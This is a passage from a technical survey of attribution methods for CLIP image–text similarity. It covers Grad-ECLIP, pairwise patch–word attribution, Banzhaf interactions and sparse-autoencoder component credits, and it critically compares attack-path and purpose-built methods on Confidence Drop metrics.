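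$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{C})$$

The vector $v_i$ is what patch $i$ has to offer, and $a_i$ is the share of attention it gets. The share depends on how well the patch's key $k_i$ fits the summary token's query $q$, and $C$ is the number of channels. Zhao and colleagues approximate the similarity as a linear function of $o$, with its gradient as the weights. The score then splits into one term per patch:

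$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

This would follow directly from the approximation if $\lambda_i = a_i$, but CLIP's attention is so concentrated that the map would then show only a few points. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescale the raw fits $q \cdot k_i$ to range from 0 to 1. Suppose three patches have fits of 10, 8 and 2, already divided by $\sqrt{C}$. Softmax gives them weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, while the rescaled weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The second patch now counts three quarters as much as the first, although the network gave it about a seventh as much attention.

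For the caption, the same calculation starts from the token that marks the end of the text. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for images but add up the last eight for text, because these settings gave the best scores. The method also works on CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, which end in an attention layer. It doesn't suit models such as ALBEF, which mix image and text in extra layers after the encoders.

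They tested the image maps on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. The scores below show zero-shot accuracy, averaged as the first half of the pixels are removed or added, with the correct class name as the caption. The last column gives pointing-game scores.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Highest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
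| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 18% |
| M2IB | 0.363 | 0.335 | 26% |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 58% |
| Grad-ECLIP, equal weight for all patches | 0.254 | 0.372 | 84% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 89% |

CLIPSurgery alters the network's layers, then compares each patch's vector with the text. It ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does much worse on deletion. Grad-ECLIP's rescaled attention weights improve it only slightly over a version that ignores attention, so most of its advantage comes from the gradients and the vectors $v_i$. M2IB may have done poorly partly because Wang and colleagues had tuned its settings for the coarser ViT-B/32.

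Zhao and colleagues criticise methods that change CLIP's structure, but Grad-ECLIP itself changes the forward pass. CLIP splits each attention layer into several heads that attend to different things, whereas Grad-ECLIP runs the layer as one large head. With the original heads, the maps also highlighted the object's surroundings. The single-head maps are cleaner, but CLIP may use those surroundings.

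They also ran a user study, which is rare in this field. Thirty-four people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher, and were right 67.6% of the time without the maps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. Everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

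### Credit for pairs of patches and words

All of these methods make separate maps for the image and the text, which cannot show whether CLIP matched the dog in the picture with the word "dog". Moeller and colleagues give credit to pairs instead. Write the score as a product of two encoders, $f(a, b) = g(a) \cdot h(b)$, and choose a reference for each input: a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

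$$\big[g(a) - g(r_a)\big]\cdot\big[h(b) - h(r_b)\big] = f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

Each bracket is a change in an encoder's output along a path from the reference to the input. Integrated Gradients can divide up that change for every entry $k$ of the output vector:

$$g_k(a) - g_k(r_a) = \sum_i (a - r_a)_i\, J^a_{ki}, \qquad J^a_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_k\big(r_a + \alpha(a - r_a)\big)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

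The same holds for the text. Putting both into the product gives a credit for image feature $i$ together with text feature $j$:

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b - r_b)_j$$

This formula correctly gives different answers for the toy model that matched a dog and a ball with the right words and the one that matched them with the wrong words. Adding up the credits for one word over the image gives a map for that word, and adding up the credits for one region gives a map of the caption.

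The pair credits sum to the four-term difference above, which Moeller and colleagues treat as roughly equal to the similarity. That requires the three terms with references to be close to zero. CLIP's training doesn't ensure this, because it never fixes what a similarity of zero means. If the similarity is 0.30 and the other terms are, say, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.20, the credits add up to 0.15. They still describe what the image and caption share beyond the references, but they don't account for the whole score.

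Computing the integrals requires many gradients, because each entry of the output vector needs its own gradient at every step. With 512 entries and the 50 steps that Moeller and colleagues use, each encoder needs 25,600 gradients. They keep each backward pass short by attributing to the second-to-last layer.

They tested the method on photographs with labelled boxes by selecting an object's name in the caption and checking which image patches received the most credit. With OpenAI's CLIP, the top-scoring patch was inside the object's box for 79.0% of the objects in COCO, compared with 54.6% for Interaction-CAM, a simpler gradient method that they show to be a special case of theirs. On Flickr30k the figures were 72.1% and 51.4%. Their method's lead was smaller for words, and on a fine-tuned CLIP model InteractionLIME was better at finding the words that mattered. InteractionLIME fits a simple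 model, as LIME does, so it explains that model and not CLIP itself.

The experiments also revealed things about CLIP that a single map would not:

- Where a photograph and its caption both contained two different objects, the credit between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. Between a name and the other object it was negative in 65.6%. Random noise around zero would give about half, so CLIP has a moderate tendency to count mismatches against a pair.
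- Swapping one object in a caption for a wrong one, which usually lowers the similarity, also lowered the credit between the word and the region: in 95.2% of the COCO examples and in 74.1% of a set with automatically generated captions.
- One open-source CLIP model placed almost all the credit for "sheep" inside the right box and very little of it for "snowboard". Ordinary contrastive training on COCO raised the share of its top patches inside the box from 63.3% to 83.2%.
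- About half of the clear failures involved scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.

The low score for "snowboard" could also mean that CLIP relies on the snow. Moeller and colleagues warn that their attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Because the product formula doesn't require a straight path, an analyst could replace the black image with an adversarial example and integrate the image encoder's gradients along the attack path. The credits would then sum to $[g(a) - g(a_{\text{adv}})]\cdot[h(b) - h(r_b)]$ and would link the attack's changes in each patch to the words they affected. Nobody appears to have tried this. The caption would still need its own reference, such as padding tokens.

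#### Pairs without gradients

One can also measure interactions by hiding features. Suppose that, for a fixed selection of the other features, the similarity is 0.30 with both a patch and a word present, 0.20 with only the patch, 0.19 with only the word and 0.18 with neither. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.19 + 0.18 = 0.09, which is how much the two add together beyond what each adds alone. This is the same four-term difference as above, applied to one patch and one word.

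The result depends on what else is visible, so the method has to average over many selections of features. Shapley interaction indices weight every selection size equally, including nearly empty images and captions of one or two words. For CLIP, Baniecki and colleagues instead use weighted Banzhaf interactions, which keep each feature independently with a fixed probability. A high probability leaves most captions readable. An image and caption with 226 features have $2^{226}$ possible selections, so any practical version has to sample them.

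These methods do not use a straight path or require words to change gradually. But they share the drawbacks of RISE, which are worse here because there are thousands of pairs to estimate.

### Which learned patterns mattered?

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) attribute the similarity to CLIP's internal components instead of patches, to find out what the model's evidence consists of. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the summary token's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary has 30,000 directions, of which at most 64 are active for any image. They label each direction by comparing a list of names with the images that activate it most.

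A component's credit estimates how far the similarity would fall if its activation $a_j$ were zero:

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

Suppose an image vector is (3, 4), with one component for each entry, and the caption's vector is (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.6. The first component gets a credit of 0.384 and the second gets −0.384. Removing the first would lower the similarity by 0.6, and removing the second would raise it by 0.4, so the credits have the right signs but only approximate sizes. They cancel because strengthening every component by the same factor lengthens the vector without turning it, which leaves the similarity unchanged. Apart from the autoencoder's constant and its reconstruction error, the credits always sum to about zero, so they rank the components but don't divide the similarity among them.

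Dreyer and colleagues contrast this with Logit Lens, a common technique that compares each component's direction with the text and ignores how active the component is in the image. When they removed components in order of credit, the similarity fell faster when their scores set the order than when Logit Lens did.

They then looked for components that mattered far more for an image than they usually do for images of its supposed class. This search found more than 220 CLIP failures of four kinds: words with two meanings ("crane"), compound nouns ("Egyptian cat"), text in the image, and misleading correlations.

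Their most convincing test concerns skin cancer. They trained a simple classifier on the image vectors of a medical CLIP model, and the attributions suggested that it treated a red tint as evidence that a lesion was not melanoma. As the attributions predicted, adding red to the test images cut its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After they retrained the classifier with random changes along the "red" direction, the same tint lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points. But the classifier had only two fixed classes, so the test is less informative about explaining a similarity between an image and a sentence.

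The method depends on its dictionary of components, many of which were hard to interpret. The labels came from a different CLIP model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the original. Dreyer and colleagues also examine only the last layer's output, so they don't show how earlier layers built the components.

### What each method answers and needs

| Method | Question | What the user must supply | What it computes from | Random element |
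|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOA | Why is this input closer to one set of examples than to another? | two sets of examples | depends on the attribution method | choice of examples |
| M2IB | Which features must stay intact to keep the match? | layer, $\beta$, $\sigma$ | one layer and its gradients | noise |
| NIB | How does the similarity change as a layer grows from zero? | layer, number of steps | one layer and its gradients | none |
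| Grad-ECLIP | Which patches or words feed the final vector and raise the score? | number of layers | attention layers and their gradients | none |
| Second-order attribution | Which patches match which words? | two references, layer | gradients of both encoders | none |
| Shapley or Banzhaf interactions | What do a patch and a word add together? | rule for hiding features | outputs only | choice of selections |
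| Component attribution | Which learned patterns affected the score? | a trained dictionary | last layer and its gradients | training of the dictionary |

Only COCOA includes a comparison in its score, but some of the others can also explain why one caption ranks above another. NIB's path through the image encoder doesn't depend on the caption, so the user can subtract one caption's image map from the other's. Subtraction also works for Grad-ECLIP if the user keeps the negative values that it normally sets to zero. It doesn't work for M2IB, which optimises its gates separately for each caption and would have to run again with the difference as its target.

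## How do attack-based methods compare with purpose-built ones on CLIP?

In the main published comparison on CLIP, the attack-path method MFABA explains images far worse than purpose-built methods do, and no better than a plain saliency map. It explains captions better than M2IB, which adds noise inside the encoder. The poor image result is probably due mostly to how the test turns a map into a mask, so it is weak evidence about attack-based methods.

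### Confidence Drop and Confidence Increase

The comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues' paper on NIB, their method that applies Integrated Gradients to one layer of an encoder. They borrowed two scores from Wang and colleagues' M2IB paper. Both scores hide the parts of an input that a map ranks as unimportant and compute the similarity again. If $o_i$ is the cosine similarity of pair $i$ before hiding and $s_i$ the similarity afterwards, then

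$$\text{Confidence Drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\; o_i - s_i)$$

and Confidence Increase is the percentage of pairs for which $s_i$ is higher than $o_i$. A good map should have a low drop, because the parts it keeps are enough for the match, and a high increase, because hiding irrelevant parts should help.

Wang and colleagues hide parts of an image by multiplying each pixel by its value in the map, so a pixel with a value of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its brightness. Words can't be dimmed this way, so the researchers keep the half of the caption's tokens with the highest attributions and replace the others with padding.

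For example, suppose three pairs have similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, which become 0.29, 0.29 and 0.20 after hiding. The drops of 0.01, 0 and 0.05 average 0.02, and the Confidence Increase is 33%. Wang and colleagues give the drop as a percentage, so they would report this average as 2. Zhu and colleagues must use the same scale, because some of their drops exceed 10 and a cosine similarity can't fall by more than 2. If a matching pair has a similarity of about 0.30, a drop of 10 on this scale removes a third of it.

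Code by frgfm, a developer of attribution tools, instead divides each drop by the original score, which would turn the 2 in this example into 7.8. Scores from different programs are therefore not always comparable.

### Results on images

Zhu and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and three datasets, Conceptual Captions (captioned web images), ImageNet and Flickr8k. Their percentages are consistent with 2,000 image–text pairs from Conceptual Captions and 1,000 each from ImageNet and Flickr8k. The table gives the Confidence Drop, then the Confidence Increase. Fast-IG is a faster version of Integrated Gradients, and Chefer and colleagues' method combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients.

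| Method | Detail of the map | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIB | patches | 0.94 / 42.5% | 0.90 / 53.1% | 1.45 / 28.1% |
| M2IB | patches | 1.12 / 39.3% | 1.16 / 49.4% | 1.47 / 28.1% |
| RISE | smooth random masks | 1.42 / 28.8% | 1.00 / 54.0% | 3.01 / 5.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues | patches | 2.01 / 33.65% | 1.66 / 44.0% | 2.62 / 26.8% |
| Grad-CAM | patches | 4.11 / 20.2% | 2.55 / 33.9% | 5.19 / 13.6% |
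| MFABA | pixels | 10.19 / 2.6% | 5.02 / 12.7% | 12.07 / 0.1% |
| Saliency map | pixels | 10.44 / 2.95% | 4.73 / 16.4% | 12.15 / 0.1% |
| Fast-IG | pixels | 10.51 / 2.9% | 4.79 / 16.9% | 12.22 / 0.1% |

MFABA's drop is 5 to 11 times NIB's. MFABA's scores are almost the same as the saliency map's, so following the attack's path seems not to have helped.

RISE, a perturbation method, does much better. On ImageNet, it nearly matches NIB's drop and has a slightly higher increase, although Zhu and colleagues say that NIB has the highest. But it falls well behind NIB and M2IB on Flickr8k. One reason may be that it used too few masks, since Zhu and colleagues list only 301 forward passes for it. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 masks per image and found that RISE almost tied with M2IB on Conceptual Captions, with a drop of 1.12 against 1.11. But RISE also had the worst drop of six methods on their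 chest X-rays (3.94, against 0.55 for M2IB), so more masks don't always solve the problem.

MFABA is also slow on CLIP, taking about four seconds per image–text pair, compared with roughly 0.4 to 0.6 seconds for NIB. Only RISE was slower, at about ten seconds. The gap between MFABA and NIB is hard to explain because Zhu and colleagues list ten backward passes for both. But their counts may not be reliable, since they list none for the saliency map, which is a gradient and so requires a backward pass.

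### Results on captions

The gap is much smaller on captions:

| Method | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIB | 0.27 / 43.95% | 0.42 / 56.1% | 0.46 / 55.3% |
| RISE | 0.80 / 43.95% | 0.99 / 46.8% | 0.89 / 46.4% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.93 / 45.3% | 1.67 / 29.9% | 1.36 / 42.6% |
| Fast-IG | 0.97 / 41.25% | 1.65 / 34.8% | 1.31 / 43.9% |
| MFABA | 1.05 / 36.25% | 1.74 / 28.5% | 1.16 / 42.6% |
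| Saliency map | 1.07 / 40.05% | 1.76 / 33.1% | 1.08 / 45.9% |
| M2IB | 1.71 / 37.4% | 2.60 / 25.4% | 2.08 / 34.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.80 / 34.4% | 2.64 / 25.7% | 2.18 / 34.2% |

MFABA ranks in the middle of the table and has a lower drop than M2IB on all three datasets. But it again does no better than the saliency map, which has a higher Confidence Increase on every dataset and nearly the same drop.

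MFABA's lead over M2IB also depends on M2IB's settings. Zhu and colleagues appear to have set $\beta$, the penalty on information, to 0.1 in the main comparison. They also test other values in their appendix. At 0.02, M2IB's text drops are 0.93, 1.39 and 1.08, all lower than MFABA's. Wang and colleagues measured a text drop of 1.06 for M2IB on Conceptual Captions in their own paper, which would tie with MFABA.

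RISE ranks second to NIB on text drop on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues explain that perturbation methods suit short texts because they can try every way of hiding the words and find the one with the highest similarity. A caption of eight tokens has only 256 combinations. RISE therefore comes close to searching directly for the best test score, which gives it an advantage over gradient-based methods.

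### Do scattered masks explain the image result?

The three methods that produce pixel-level maps have the worst image drops on every dataset, and their scores are close together. Only one of them follows an attack, which suggests that the test penalises the level of detail in the maps.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the values in a map follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, and the software divides them all by the largest. Among 50,176 pixels, the largest value is typically about 11 times the average, so the average pixel keeps only 9% of its brightness and the masked picture is nearly black with bright specks. ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches. With one value per patch, the largest is typically about 4.5 times the average, so the average patch keeps 22% of its brightness. The patch-level mask also dims neighbouring pixels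 by similar amounts, so edges and textures remain visible.

The caption results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues hide half of the tokens for every method, so a scattered map hides no more than a dense one, and MFABA's large disadvantage disappears. The comparison is imperfect because captions pass through a different encoder.

The two papers' scores for the saliency map provide more direct evidence. Both teams tested it on images from Conceptual Captions with the same version of CLIP:

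| Image Confidence Drop | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M2IB | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Saliency map | 1.99 | 10.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.96 | 4.11 |

M2IB's score hardly changes, but in the later study the saliency map's drop is five times as large and its Confidence Increase falls from 23% to 3%. Neither paper explains the difference. Wang and colleagues may have smoothed the map or calculated gradients for patches instead of pixels. Since MFABA's scores closely follow the saliency map's, the same processing might have reduced MFABA's drop to about 2 as well. That would still be worse than NIB and M2IB, but better than Grad-CAM.

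### Other possible causes

MFABA's weakness on vision transformers could explain why it only ties with the saliency map on CLIP. It also scored slightly below the saliency map on ViT-B/16 in Zhu and colleagues' AttEXplore++ tests, which involved no text, so the captions may not have caused the tie. But the type of network doesn't explain the large gap between MFABA and Grad-CAM or RISE, because the CLIP comparison used the same transformer for every method.

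The comparison also leaves out AGI and AttEXplore, which did better than MFABA on both transformer classifiers. Its test of attack-path methods therefore relies on the weakest of the three for this kind of network. The three MFABA developers on the NIB team probably knew how to run it properly, but they also had an interest in showing that their new method was better.

The choice of loss may also matter. The NIB paper doesn't specify which loss MFABA used, though the ten backward passes suggest an attack of about ten steps. A softmax over a single caption, for instance, would fail because it always gives that caption a probability of 1, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. MFABA's reasonable text scores make a complete failure unlikely, but a loss that worked for captions could still have been a poor choice for images.

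CLIP's image encoder may also be part of the difficulty. Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, trained the encoder further with adversarial examples. They report that this made its attribution maps significantly easier to interpret, including on unfamiliar datasets. Robust classifiers also produce clearer maps. If MFABA's maps improved in the same way, its poor result on ordinary CLIP would be partly due to the encoder's noisy gradients.

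The masking problem is the best supported of these explanations because it accounts for both how the methods group and why the two papers disagree. The transformer explains why MFABA has no advantage over a plain gradient. The effect of the loss is unknown, but one more experiment could measure it.

### What Confidence Drop rewards

A map can get an excellent Confidence Drop by hiding almost nothing. If the map is 1 at every pixel, the image doesn't change and the drop is zero. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, since a map could be 0 at one corner pixel and 1 everywhere else.

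Confidence Increase can mislead in a similar way, because it counts any rise in similarity, however small. Darkening a whole photograph by 1% would barely change its similarity to the caption, but might raise it about half the time. A map with no information could then score near 50% on this metric, close to NIB's best image score.

Real results suggest that this is more than a theoretical concern. A smaller $\beta$ lets more through M2IB's bottleneck, and in Zhu and colleagues' appendix, the image drop improves steadily as $\beta$ falls:

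| $\beta$ | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.97 | 2.15 | 3.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.25 |
| NIB, for comparison | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.45 |

When $\beta$ is 0.02 or below, M2IB has a lower drop than NIB on all three datasets, although NIB still has a slightly higher increase in nearly every case. NIB's lead on image drop therefore depends on the value of $\beta$ that Zhu and colleagues used for M2IB.

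The better Confidence Drop scores with a smaller $\beta$ could mean that the metric favours maps that hide little, or that a smaller $\beta$ gives better maps. Wang and colleagues' retraining test, where a larger rise in the loss means a better map, is evidence against the second explanation. At the same layer and noise level, the loss rose by 12.7% with $\beta$ at 0.1 and by 8.9% with $\beta$ at 0.01.

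The shape of a mask can also add evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch "balloon". Wang and colleagues cite Rong and colleagues, who raise this kind of objection and propose replacing hidden pixels with averages of their neighbours to make the outline harder to see.

Finally, Confidence Drop measures similarity to only one caption. If a mask lowers an image's similarity to every caption by the same amount, the score shows a drop even though CLIP still ranks the captions in the same order. A better measure would be how much of the correct caption's lead over the other captions remains after masking.

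### An independent comparison

A different group, Zhao and colleagues, developed Grad-ECLIP and measured how masking affects CLIP's answers. They tested three of the methods in the table above, but no attack-path method. Their results show how much the ranking of methods depends on the score used.

On ImageNet, each method's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. M2IB scored −0.028, while Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.025. In the NIB study, M2IB had beaten that method on image drop and increase on all three datasets. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, and Wang and colleagues had tuned M2IB for the coarser one, but the choice of score probably also affects the ranking.

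Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on captions by adding words back one at a time, starting with the word the map ranked highest. After each word, they searched for the matching image or text in COCO. The average success rate on text retrieval was 25.4% with Grad-ECLIP's ranking, 23.0% with the ranking from Chefer and colleagues' method, and 2.4% with M2IB's. This agrees with the NIB study, where M2IB also did poorly on text. It also makes MFABA's lead over M2IB on captions less impressive, because M2IB may be unusually weak there.

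RISE's results are harder to reconcile. Zhao and colleagues judged from example heatmaps that it was the worst method for explaining CLIP, but left it out of the scored comparison because it needs so much computation. But in the NIB study, RISE had the highest image Confidence Increase on ImageNet. Either its maps contain useful information that people find hard to see, or smooth maps that keep much of the photograph visible score well on Confidence Increase.

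### A fair test

A fair comparison would first give every map the same resolution. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, the natural choice is one value per patch. The network multiplies the 3,072 numbers in each patch by the same matrix $W$ to get a vector. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to that vector, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $W^\top g$, so the fine pattern within every patch is a mixture of the same fixed filters. Summing the pixel attributions within each patch would therefore lose little useful information about location.

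The evaluator should then keep the same number of patches for every method, such as the 12 highest-ranked in each map, instead of multiplying the image by the map's values. This would prevent a method from gaining an advantage by hiding less of the image. Repeating the test with the hidden patches blurred, replaced by neighbouring averages, and blacked out would show whether the ranking of methods depends on how the patches are filled.

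Finding the cause of a poor result requires more than one network. A suitable set would include a classifier and a CLIP model with the same kind of vision transformer, and another such pair with ResNet encoders. The ResNet pair wouldn't match exactly, because CLIP's version ends in an attention layer. The evaluator should also run each CLIP model in two ways: as a zero-shot classifier with fixed captions, and on single image–caption pairs. The pattern of failures would then help to identify the cause:

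| Where attack-path methods do badly | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| on both transformers but neither ResNet | network architecture |
| on both CLIP models but neither classifier | CLIP's training or its similarity score |
| on single pairs but not in zero-shot classification | lack of a fixed set of classes |
| with pixel-level maps but not patch-level ones | masking |

The comparison should include AGI, MFABA and AttEXplore, all with the same losses. On single image–caption pairs, one loss could lower the caption's similarity to the image directly, and another could lower its lead over the average of many unrelated captions. Adding SmoothGrad, which uses no attack, would show whether the attack helps. The test also needs maps that contain no information about the model: a random map, a uniform map and a bright spot in the centre, where photographers usually place the main object. If MFABA's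 pixel-level maps score no better than random pixels, a drop of 10 does not show which pixels mattered.

The comparison should use several scores, because existing ones give conflicting results. Insertion and deletion could track how far the correct caption scores above the others, or the retrieval accuracy that Zhao and colleagues measured. Zhu and colleagues avoided these scores because they had no labels or class confidences, but a retrieval test needs only paired captions. They also rejected retraining as too demanding, but Wang and colleagues retrained with 2,000 pairs, so a smaller study could include retraining for a few methods.

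The evaluator should choose each method's settings on separate images and report error margins for the final scores. On Flickr8k, for example, NIB's image drop is only 0.02 lower than M2IB's, and Zhu and colleagues give no error margin, so it is unclear whether the difference is meaningful.
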